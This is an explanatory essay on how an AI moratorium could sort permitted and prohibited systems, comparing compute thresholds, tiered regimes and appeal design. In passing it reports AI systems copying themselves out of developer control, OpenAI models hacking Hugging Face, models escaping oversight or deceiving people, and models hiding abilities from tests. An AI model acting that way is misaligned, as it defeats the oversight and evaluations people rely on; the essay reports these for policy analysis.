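# Deciding which AI systems and uses stay permitted under a moratorium, and how those decisions can be appealed

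## What a moratorium on AI has to sort

A moratorium on AI development is a legally binding halt on specified AI activities, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Hardly anyone who proposes one wants to switch off every AI system, so someone has to decide which systems, training runs, uses and research projects must stop. Each official decision is a classification of an activity as permitted, permitted under conditions, or prohibited. Some classifications will be too strict and others too lenient. A developer whose activity is restricted may seek an exemption, which allows one applicant to do what the rule otherwise forbids, or appeal to someone other than the official who made the decision.

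A few technical terms recur in every proposal. Training is the process in which computers produce a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that fits an existing model to a task or changes its behaviour. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as writing code, summarising a contract or describing a photograph, whereas a narrow system does one, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

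FLOP (floating-point operations) measure the number of arithmetic steps in a training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 x 10^24 FLOP. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, when there is no model yet to test.

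### Two other things called a moratorium

In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a pause on regulating AI rather than on developing it. The 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, originally contained a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. MultiState, in *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, expected the clause to block Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, state rules on chatbot disclosure, and probably state rules on testing autonomous vehicles. General laws against discrimination or consumer fraud would have survived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause in July 2025.

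Even that moratorium needed exceptions, and its drafters had trouble writing them. A late amendment shortened it to five years and tried to add a carve-out (an exception for a whole category, written into the rule in advance) for state laws on child sexual abuse material and on performers' voices and likenesses. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the carve-out probably failed. It protected those laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law written about AI-made imitations of singers puts nearly all of its burden on AI companies. A carve-out from a moratorium on AI itself could likewise set a condition that the uses it names can't meet.

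The other usage concerns data center construction. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", which overstates the bill's effect. A ban on new construction slows the growth of computing power, but by itself it leaves companies free to train whatever they like in their existing data centers. Local votes against data centers are even further from a halt on AI. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, estimated that the November 2026 elections would include roughly 45 such ballot measures and attributed them mainly to concerns about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

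### Why a halt has to leave some AI running

Some of the strongest advocates of a halt expect a good deal of AI to continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda written for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Barnett and Scher believe that companies are on course to build systems far more capable than people without any robust means of controlling them, and that human extinction is a likely result. They propose a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophe. They think this could take decades.

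Barnett and Scher divide the Halt into stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A short-term pause of months or years would follow, perhaps in the United States alone at first if American companies had a large enough lead. A long-term moratorium with worldwide enforcement would come next. Some AI activities would continue during the moratorium, such as the use of narrow systems in biology and medicine, and the range of permitted activities would grow as understanding of AI improved.

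Barnett and Scher say that some AI systems will pose minimal risk and could run during a moratorium. How to identify those systems is one of some 400 open research questions they list, and they suggest a few approaches. Researchers might use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They might also consider how narrow the application is, or draw on AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators. These are all research directions, and an official could not yet use any of them as a test for whether to permit a system.

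The agenda also gives several reasons why the question is hard. Dangerous and harmless AI work use much the same chips and data centers, so an inspector cannot easily tell from outside which is which. If a short run of extra training, known as fine-tuning, can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, the authority has to watch quite small amounts of computing. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability, so a computing limit that was right in one year may be too high a few years later.

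Which AI systems and uses stay permitted also depends on which harms the moratorium is meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher ask whether a regime should cover only extinction, or also events that would kill billions or millions. A regime aimed only at extinction could permit a model that helps a terrorist group kill thousands, while one aimed at all serious misuse would have to examine many more products. People who agree that AI needs a halt can therefore disagree about most individual classifications.

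Stopping all AI would be simpler than sorting it, but the main argument against doing so is as much political as humanitarian. Barnett and Scher point out that earlier bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be very useful, economically and militarily, well before the point at which they think progress must stop. They also list public disapproval among the things that could make a long moratorium harder to sustain. The public would quickly disapprove of a halt that took away a hospital's diagnostic software. But every exception gives developers a reason to describe dangerous projects as safe.

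Barnett and Scher say less about who should decide. They acknowledge that central control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian rule, and they ask how governments could avoid it. But they give only an overview of the institutions a pause would need, explaining that institutions are not their area of expertise. MIRI's team went further in November 2025 with a draft treaty, whose lists and thresholds are the most detailed yet.

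### The position in late 2026

The industry's leaders have moved somewhat closer to the advocates of a halt, but they propose slower progress under voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that two things persuaded him: signs across the industry of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and an episode in which OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would be worth having. He proposes outside evaluators embedded in each company, cooperation among developers, and common safety standards in democratic countries that could lead to international agreements.

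Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, though Hassabis said parts of it would need another look. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster. A scheme like this can work without public lists because each company judges for itself what counts as going too fast, which leaves outsiders with no classification to challenge.

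Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, has agreed to slow down. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, a day before the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council they were willing to slow down (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, according to White, and said China had no plans to slow its own development.

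*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described efforts in the United States and the United Kingdom to ban superintelligent AI by statute. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the Senate and the House in late September 2026. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

A moratorium leaves much to be decided about which systems it covers. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, describes the House version of a bill to pause AI development. The bill generally defines an "advanced AI system" as one that took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations to train, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. (Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold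 by switching number formats.) Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced model.

A permanent ban on superintelligence accompanies this temporary pause, and its definition of superintelligence has already changed. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A model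 that equals good professionals in law, programming and mathematics but surpasses them in none could meet the first definition but not the second. Both texts separately ban systems able to disempower humanity. Some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so a developer would want to know in advance whether the definition covers a project.

Casar also says that the bill bans models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people, and "AI building AI". The bill therefore sorts systems by at least three criteria: how much computing went into a system, how it compares with people, and whether it has particular dangerous abilities. A developer can calculate the amount of computing before training starts, but someone has to test for the other two and judge the results.

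"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters. That is roughly right according to The Standard's account of the pause, since the ban on deployment applies to unreleased systems. But a company could not modify or fine-tune a covered model that was already on the market, and The Standard mentions no exception for repairs. A developer that found a dangerous flaw might have to choose between leaving it in place and withdrawing the product. Even after release, the department could order potentially dangerous systems off the internet or have them disabled, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

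In an invented example, the driving-model case, a company wants to use 3 x 10^24 FLOP to train a self-driving system based on a general vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The House bill's compute threshold would allow the run, which is less than a third of that limit. The MIRI draft treaty would prohibit it, because it is three times the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the underlying model had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the House bill's pause on modification and fine-tuning would also apply to the project. None of these results depends on whether a self-driving car endangers humanity, which is the question the company would most like to argue.

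The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce this one in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reported that Democrats won both chambers in November, which would make Congress more receptive to the bill, but Trump could still veto it.

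Anyone drafting a workable moratorium must make a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The drafter first chooses what to classify and how to treat anything listed as neither permitted nor prohibited, then draws lines for training runs and models, narrow systems and models already in use, prohibited uses, and research. Next, the drafter sets the terms for exemptions and provides a power to restrict individual models in an emergency, as a US order did to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Finally, developers need a way to contest a decision before the agency that made it, in court, and, if the moratorium rests on a treaty, before an international body.

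## Choosing what to classify and what the default is

The thing an AI rule sorts, called its unit of classification, has to be something an official can find and examine. The five main candidates are a training run, a finished model, a use, a research project, and a chip cluster, which is a group of specialised processors wired together.

| Unit | What an official can observe | When | What slips through |
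|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The planned amount of computing, activity in the data center | Before and during the run | Capable models that need less computing; whatever people later do with the model |
| Model | Results of tests | After training | Abilities the tests miss; later changes to the model |
| Use | Products on sale, contracts, complaints | Mostly after deployment | Private use; the same model's other abilities |
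| Research project | Funding applications, publications, interviews with staff | Often once work is under way | Small teams that keep quiet |
| Chip cluster | Shipments, location, electricity consumption | Before any computing starts | What the chips compute, unless inspectors have access; clusters below the size limit |

Large training runs are the easiest to police because there are so few of them. Only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). But the amount of computing is an indirect measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what worries policymakers and what can be measured. Better data and algorithms would also keep improving models under any fixed limit, as Finke (2026) points out in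 *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

Testing a finished model measures the danger more directly, but by then the model exists and someone may have stolen it. Models can also change after their initial training. Reasoning models get much of their ability from a large second stage, which rewards an already trained language model for good answers. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thresholds that predated this method would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. If developers learn to update models continually, there may be no fixed version to approve. The paper argues for regulating the companies instead. This makes sense for audits and reporting, but under a moratorium an official would still have to tell each company which of its activities to stop.

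MIRI's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines three of the five units. It limits training runs and restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It also requires anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would first establish whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Research is harder to monitor because a few people with a whiteboard may be enough to develop a better algorithm, so the draft relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

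The limit on clusters makes the limit on training runs partly enforceable. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic perform roughly 8 x 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would take about four years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but about two weeks to pass 10^22 FLOP, above which the treaty requires approval. It could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in less than a day.

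### Why lists of uses and lists of models both leave gaps

None of those three units restricts what people do with a finished model. A list of permitted uses can do that for a narrow system, because a model that predicts protein shapes cannot write a phishing email. A general-purpose model has no such built-in limit. If an agency approves one for answering customers' questions about their electricity bills, the model still has every ability it acquired in training, and an employee, or a thief with a copy of its parameters, could use it to write malicious code. The approval restricts only the company that applied for it, and only while someone checks that it complies. If the agency is worried about what a model can do, it also has to classify the model or its training.

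A list of permitted models has the opposite weakness. An agency approves a model by testing what it can do, but the approval does not settle whether the police may use the model to track protesters, or whether a company may run ten thousand copies of it at once with internet access. A moratorium that covers both kinds of harm needs one set of rules for which models developers may build and another for how anyone may use them.

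In the hypothetical driving-model case, the outcome depends on what officials classify. If they classify uses, driving a car is an ordinary commercial purpose and the company can probably go ahead. If they classify training runs, the MIRI limit prohibits this one whatever its purpose. If they classify models, they can't decide until the company has trained the system and someone has tested how much of the original model's general ability it retains.

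### How the objective shapes the lists

Governments may want a halt for different reasons. Finke mentions AI escaping human control, military AI undermining deterrence, engineered pandemics and rising unemployment. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about loss of control, but they expect people who don't share that concern could support the same halt. Each reason would lead to a different list of permitted AI systems and uses.

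A halt aimed at superintelligence would restrict systems with broad general ability or skill at AI research, and the large training runs that produce them. It could leave alone a small model that designs viral proteins, because that model could not take over. A halt aimed at biological or cyber misuse would put the same model near the top of the prohibited list. It might also have to withdraw chatbots already on sale, if they gave attackers useful help. A halt aimed at job loss would judge systems by how much paid work they can do and how cheaply. It would treat the protein model as harmless, but call-centre software as a serious concern, along with the self-driving system in the invented case, which threatens the livelihoods of taxi and lorry drivers.

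The objective also determines when something can come off the prohibited list. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear, biological and naval arms, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He then graded seven possible conditions for raising a limit on training compute. One is a fixed date, which is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is any safer, and companies could use the wait to prepare for rapid development afterward. He gave a high mark for accuracy only to progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope.

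Preparedness is hard to measure. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output. In an experiment by Zou and colleagues that Finke describes, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in a combined 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years while a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could agree to a two-year extension or end the agreement. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. Covering all three risks would help hold a mixed coalition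 together, but a system could then stay prohibited because of unemployment even after researchers had learned to control it. And since an extension needs agreement, a state that wanted the halt to end could apparently end it by rejecting every proposed condition.

Governments could instead restrict dangerous capabilities directly. Finke's examples are systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's cognitive work, or carry out cyberattacks of a given severity. Such limits would not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would describe the danger itself. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers could not game, so he prefers a limit that inspectors can verify, with conditions for relaxing it.

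### When a system is on neither list

Someone will build a system that appears on neither list, however long the lists are. The default rule determines whether the developer may proceed until an official prohibits the system or must wait until an official allows it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a broad prohibition. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the Convention does not prohibit, such as industry, farming, medicine or law enforcement, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. It also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which was partly the intention, according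 to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*.

The Convention also has three lists, called schedules, but their purpose is to guide verification. Schedule 1 covers high-risk chemicals with little or no peaceful use, as the WTO explains, and the Convention strictly limits their transfer between countries. A chemical can be a weapon without appearing on any schedule, because its intended purpose determines whether it is one, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. Another OPCW document, *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, gives the example of chlorine, which is on no schedule. Industry around the world relies on it, but attackers have also used it as a weapon in recent years. The Convention's default is prohibition, but people with peaceful purposes rarely notice it, and a water company can still buy chlorine without asking the OPCW first.

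An AI moratorium could borrow this approach by prohibiting every system above a modest size unless its purpose is on a permitted list and its type and scale fit that purpose. The type and scale test would help with the driving model, because an inspector could ask why a car needs a model that also writes software. But because the criterion depends on intent, it would stop someone who was training a model to design nerve agents but not a company with peaceful intentions. People who fear superintelligence expect that such a company could still build it and lose control.

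British drug law has tried both defaults. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans particular substances and chemical families, and officials had to gather evidence of harm before adding more. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) describes how underground chemists kept evading the bans by making small changes to the molecules. From 2011 ministers could impose temporary bans while officials gathered evidence, but they still had to identify each substance first.

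The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* reversed the default for substances the older law had missed. It bans producing or supplying any substance for consumption if it affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The UK Police Law Blog observed that such a wide definition needed a similarly wide list of exceptions. Medicines, tobacco and caffeine are exempt, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Ministers can add exemptions if they consult the government's drug advisers and both Houses of Parliament approve, but they can remove only those that ministers added.

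The Act ended the open trade. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling new psychoactive substances, and reported a considerable fall in use among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office knew of no harm to trade in exempted goods, and nobody had amended the list of exemptions. Courts rejected every challenge to the Act's coverage, including an argument that nitrous oxide was exempt as a medicine. But street dealers took over much of the supply, use in prisons stayed high, and new substances seem to have kept appearing. Because the ban covered the whole country, the Home Office had no comparison group and could not be sure which changes the Act had caused.

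The figures on deaths are worse. Deen and colleagues compared the three years before the Act with the three years after it. Deaths in which toxicologists detected a new psychoactive substance rose from 91 to 202, an increase of 122% (misprinted in the paper as 222%), while other drug deaths rose by 8%. Detections of new stimulants fell from 36 to 8, but detections of synthetic cannabinoids rose from 38 to 157.

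*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) examined deaths from 2007 to 2022 and concluded that Chinese controls on producers had mattered more than British law. China banned many families of synthetic cannabinoids in May 2021, and detections in British deaths fell from 112 that year to 14 the next. The analysis is descriptive, so other changes in the drug market may explain part of the fall. Germany's 2016 law, which banned whole groups of substances, also seems to have disappointed. For *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* (2022), Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues interviewed 193 drug users, care workers and law enforcement staff, who reported that little had changed in practice for users.

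A blanket ban still requires someone to examine things one at a time. Rock and colleagues give the example of phenylpiracetam, which acts on receptors in the nervous system. Nobody had formally tested whether it was psychoactive, so they could not count it as banned. A prohibition on AI systems "capable of" some dangerous task would have the same problem, because someone would have to demonstrate the capability in each system. The Chinese evidence also favours control at the point of production. This approach is more promising for AI than for drugs because very few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of producers to track new chips.

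The draft treaty sets the default according to training compute. Developers may train below 10^22 FLOP without approval, but need approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If all training required approval, the agency would have to rule on student projects and spam filters.

### Who makes the first decision

Under the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, sellers classify their own goods and bear the risk of being wrong. Someone who supplies a banned substance and ought to have suspected what it was can be imprisoned for up to seven years. A police inspector or a local authority can also issue a prohibition notice based on a reasonable belief. The notice takes effect immediately and must state its grounds. If the recipient ignores it, a court can make an order.

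An AI moratorium could likewise let developers make the first decision, as the EU AI Act does for some systems. Developers know their products best and can decide quickly, but they have an interest in finding those products safe. An agency is more independent, but it needs expert staff and may take months. A numerical threshold is quick to apply and hard to influence by lobbying once it is in force. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls it a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

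The choice affects what a developer can contest later. A company that classifies its own system has nothing to appeal until an official disagrees, perhaps in a prosecution. If an agency classifies the system, it may rely on a faulty test or misread a file, and an appeal can correct that. If classification depends only on a numerical threshold, the only possible error is in the calculation. The company in the driving-model case does not dispute that its run needs 3 x 10^24 FLOP, so an appeal would be useless and it would have to ask for an exemption.

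### How many mistakes to expect

When dangerous systems are rare, even an accurate screen restricts mostly safe ones. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous. The screen catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It restricts 45 dangerous systems and about 498 safe ones, and misses 5 dangerous ones. About 11 in 12 restricted systems are safe.

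Most developers who appealed would therefore deserve to win, and a high success rate would not show that the agency was incompetent. But appeals would also release some dangerous systems. If all 543 developers appealed, and the reviewers were as accurate as the original screen and made their errors independently of it, they would release about 473 safe systems and four or five dangerous ones. The number of dangerous systems in operation would nearly double, from 5 to 9 or 10.

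Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does. A stricter screen might catch 99% of dangerous systems but wrongly flag 30% of safe ones. On average it would miss one dangerous system in every two rounds of screening, instead of five in each round, and it would restrict 2,985 safe systems instead of 498. The change is worth making if one miss does at least as much harm as about 550 wrongful restrictions, which is clearly true for systems that could kill millions but probably not for those that help run small frauds. The stricter screen would also give six times as many developers a good case for appeal, so the agency would need a larger appeals office and would have to keep each system restricted until its appeal was over.

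Appeals cannot find the missed systems, because no developer challenges a decision in its own favour. Inspectors, rival companies or whistleblowers would have to find them. If a single miss could be catastrophic, even the stricter screen is inadequate, because with 50 dangerous systems and independent errors it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one (1 - 0.99^50). The agency would then have to stop most dangerous systems before anyone built them. This is the main argument for a blunt limit on training runs, even though the limit would also stop the company that wants to build a self-driving car.

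## Setting the line for training runs and models

The MIRI draft treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold). Article IV also limits post-training, which is further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP.

To get a training run approved, the developer's government would have to report it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the treaty, and give the agency's staff access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. Once training was under way, the agency could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

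Article II defines a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. Developers must report either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they can't lower their totals by using less precise arithmetic. But the limits apply to each run separately, and neither article has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train an old model ten times at 9 x 10^22 FLOP and almost reach 10^24 in total. Each run would need approval, so preventing this would depend on inspectors noticing the pattern and refusing.

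### Why these numbers

Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses. Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous abilities, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They therefore chose 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 x 10^24). They left this gap to allow for better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

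The limit on post-training is lower in order to cover models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. No treaty could stop people from using downloaded copies, but a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP could prevent large modifications.

The Monitored Threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have also seemed harmless so far, although Scher and colleagues would keep watching them in case better methods made them harmful.

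These thresholds fit the treaty's 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. At that speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could evade the approval rule quite easily. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for a prohibited run, would take about two years.

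A smaller chip limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A limit of 16 chips is well within that difficult range, and they acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to eight.

### Presuming the worst

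The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft provides that development that breaks the Article IV limits without the agency's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

This presumption means governments don't have to argue about motives. If one country discovers a secret run of 10^25 FLOP in another, it doesn't have to prove what the model was for, and the other country gains nothing by claiming that it was for weather forecasts. But the presumption also treats an honest mistake the same as a deliberate attempt to cause a global catastrophe. The clause might even cover a run of 2 x 10^22 FLOP whose developer forgot to ask for approval, since the approval rule is also in Article IV. The clause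 offers no way to rebut the presumption, whereas a developer can contest the EU AI Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

In the invented driving-model case, an ordinary company plans a training run of 3 x 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 35 days on 1,000 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. That many chips would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices and would have to be in a monitored facility. The run is three times the Strict Threshold and about the same size as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. If the company went ahead without authorisation, the treaty would treat its self-driving system as an attempt to build superintelligence. The agency could authorise a carve-out, and self-driving vehicles are one of the draft's examples.

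The company may face an even lower limit. Article II counts any training after a model's initial training as post-training. If the company starts from an existing vision-language model, its limit is therefore 10^23 FLOP, and the planned run is 30 times too large. If it trains a new model from scratch, the limit is 10^24 FLOP. A company willing to shrink its project could therefore use ten times as much compute to train a new general model as to adapt an existing one. This is an odd incentive for a treaty meant to discourage new general models, although inspectors could still refuse the larger run.

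### Sorting by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Other proposals draw the line much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and only four give compute thresholds. Their limits on training range from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Both figures come from people who want to prevent superintelligence, so the gap reflects a disagreement about how much else a moratorium should stop.

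*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is one of the proposals with a limit of 10^27. He argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system can carry out complex actions in many steps without much human supervision. A general one can do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. An intelligent one, in his sense, matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A system with only one of these properties is not especially dangerous. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent but can only predict protein shapes.

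Aguirre would regulate systems in five tiers:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus requirements such as a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
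| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

One of Aguirre's two compute caps limits training to 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote. The other limits how fast a system can run to 10^20 operations a second, or very roughly 100,000 H100s. Only an international agreement could raise either cap. Developers would also have to report the computing used for any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft has no limit on running speed, because it is meant to stop training before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run.

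His method of counting closes the gap that the MIRI draft leaves between successive runs. A fine-tuned model's total includes the computing used to train the original. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), the small model's total also includes the computing used to train the large one. In the driving-model case, the total would pass the reporting threshold if training the original vision-language model had taken more than 7 x 10^24 FLOP.

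Aguirre gives autonomous vehicles as an example of strong autonomy without generality, so an ordinary self-driving system would fall in RT-1, which has no restrictions on training. But the driving model starts from a model that can describe photographs and answer questions. If it keeps those abilities, it may also count as general and belong in RT-2. If it drives as well as a professional, someone could argue that it is also intelligent, although Aguirre requires expert performance across a broad range of tasks for a general system. The company could therefore spend months arguing about its tier, whereas under the MIRI draft it would know the answer from one calculation.

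Aguirre recognises that definitions are harder here. He would reserve hard limits for superintelligence and rely on liability, licensing and strong institutions for everything below it. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the developer was not at fault, unless an approved safety case showed that the system belonged in a safer category. He expects companies to avoid building such systems until they can make them trustworthy.

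Aguirre also concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent seriously disruptive systems "unless it is quite low". The MIRI limit is quite low, so it stops a self-driving project. Aguirre's cap leaves room for that project, but also for general systems that could do great harm if his licensing authority misjudged them. The lower limit is the better choice for anyone who expects regulators to make such mistakes and thinks one could be fatal.

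### Why not test what a model can do?

Capability tests appear to avoid this choice. An authority that prohibited models able to design a pathogen or automate AI research could approve a large but harmless driving model and still block a small, dangerous one. The rule would not need to change whenever someone found a way to train with less compute. Even people who favour compute thresholds often see them as a rough first step. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes them as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

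Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capabilities, but they reject the idea because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the model after training would be too late for their purpose, because the authority would then have to control how people ran the model as well as how they trained new ones, which would require more invasive monitoring.

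Researchers can predict general trends fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. On this scale, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

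An inspector could not tell from a forecast of general capability whether a particular model could do a particular dangerous thing. For example, some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and worse on one that used images. New methods can also change the trend. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because developers were about to introduce reasoning models.

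Tests of finished models also have problems. Ho and colleagues point out that many benchmarks are unrealistic and some contain a lot of errors. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing power the model is allowed to use to answer. An agency could therefore miss an ability that appears only under conditions it didn't test.

Developers may also train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI trends, treats this as a reason for only slight scepticism about measured progress, because models do generalise to some extent. But under a moratorium, a developer seeking approval would want a low score on dangerous abilities. Evidence about inflated scores is little help in estimating how often a test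 would miss an ability that a developer, or the model itself, had reason to hide.

The MIRI draft lets the agency test models during training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and halt a run if a result is worrying. A reassuring result doesn't entitle the developer to go above 10^24 FLOP. This seems sensible, because the tests are unreliable and a missed danger could do a lot of harm.

### How a fixed number ages

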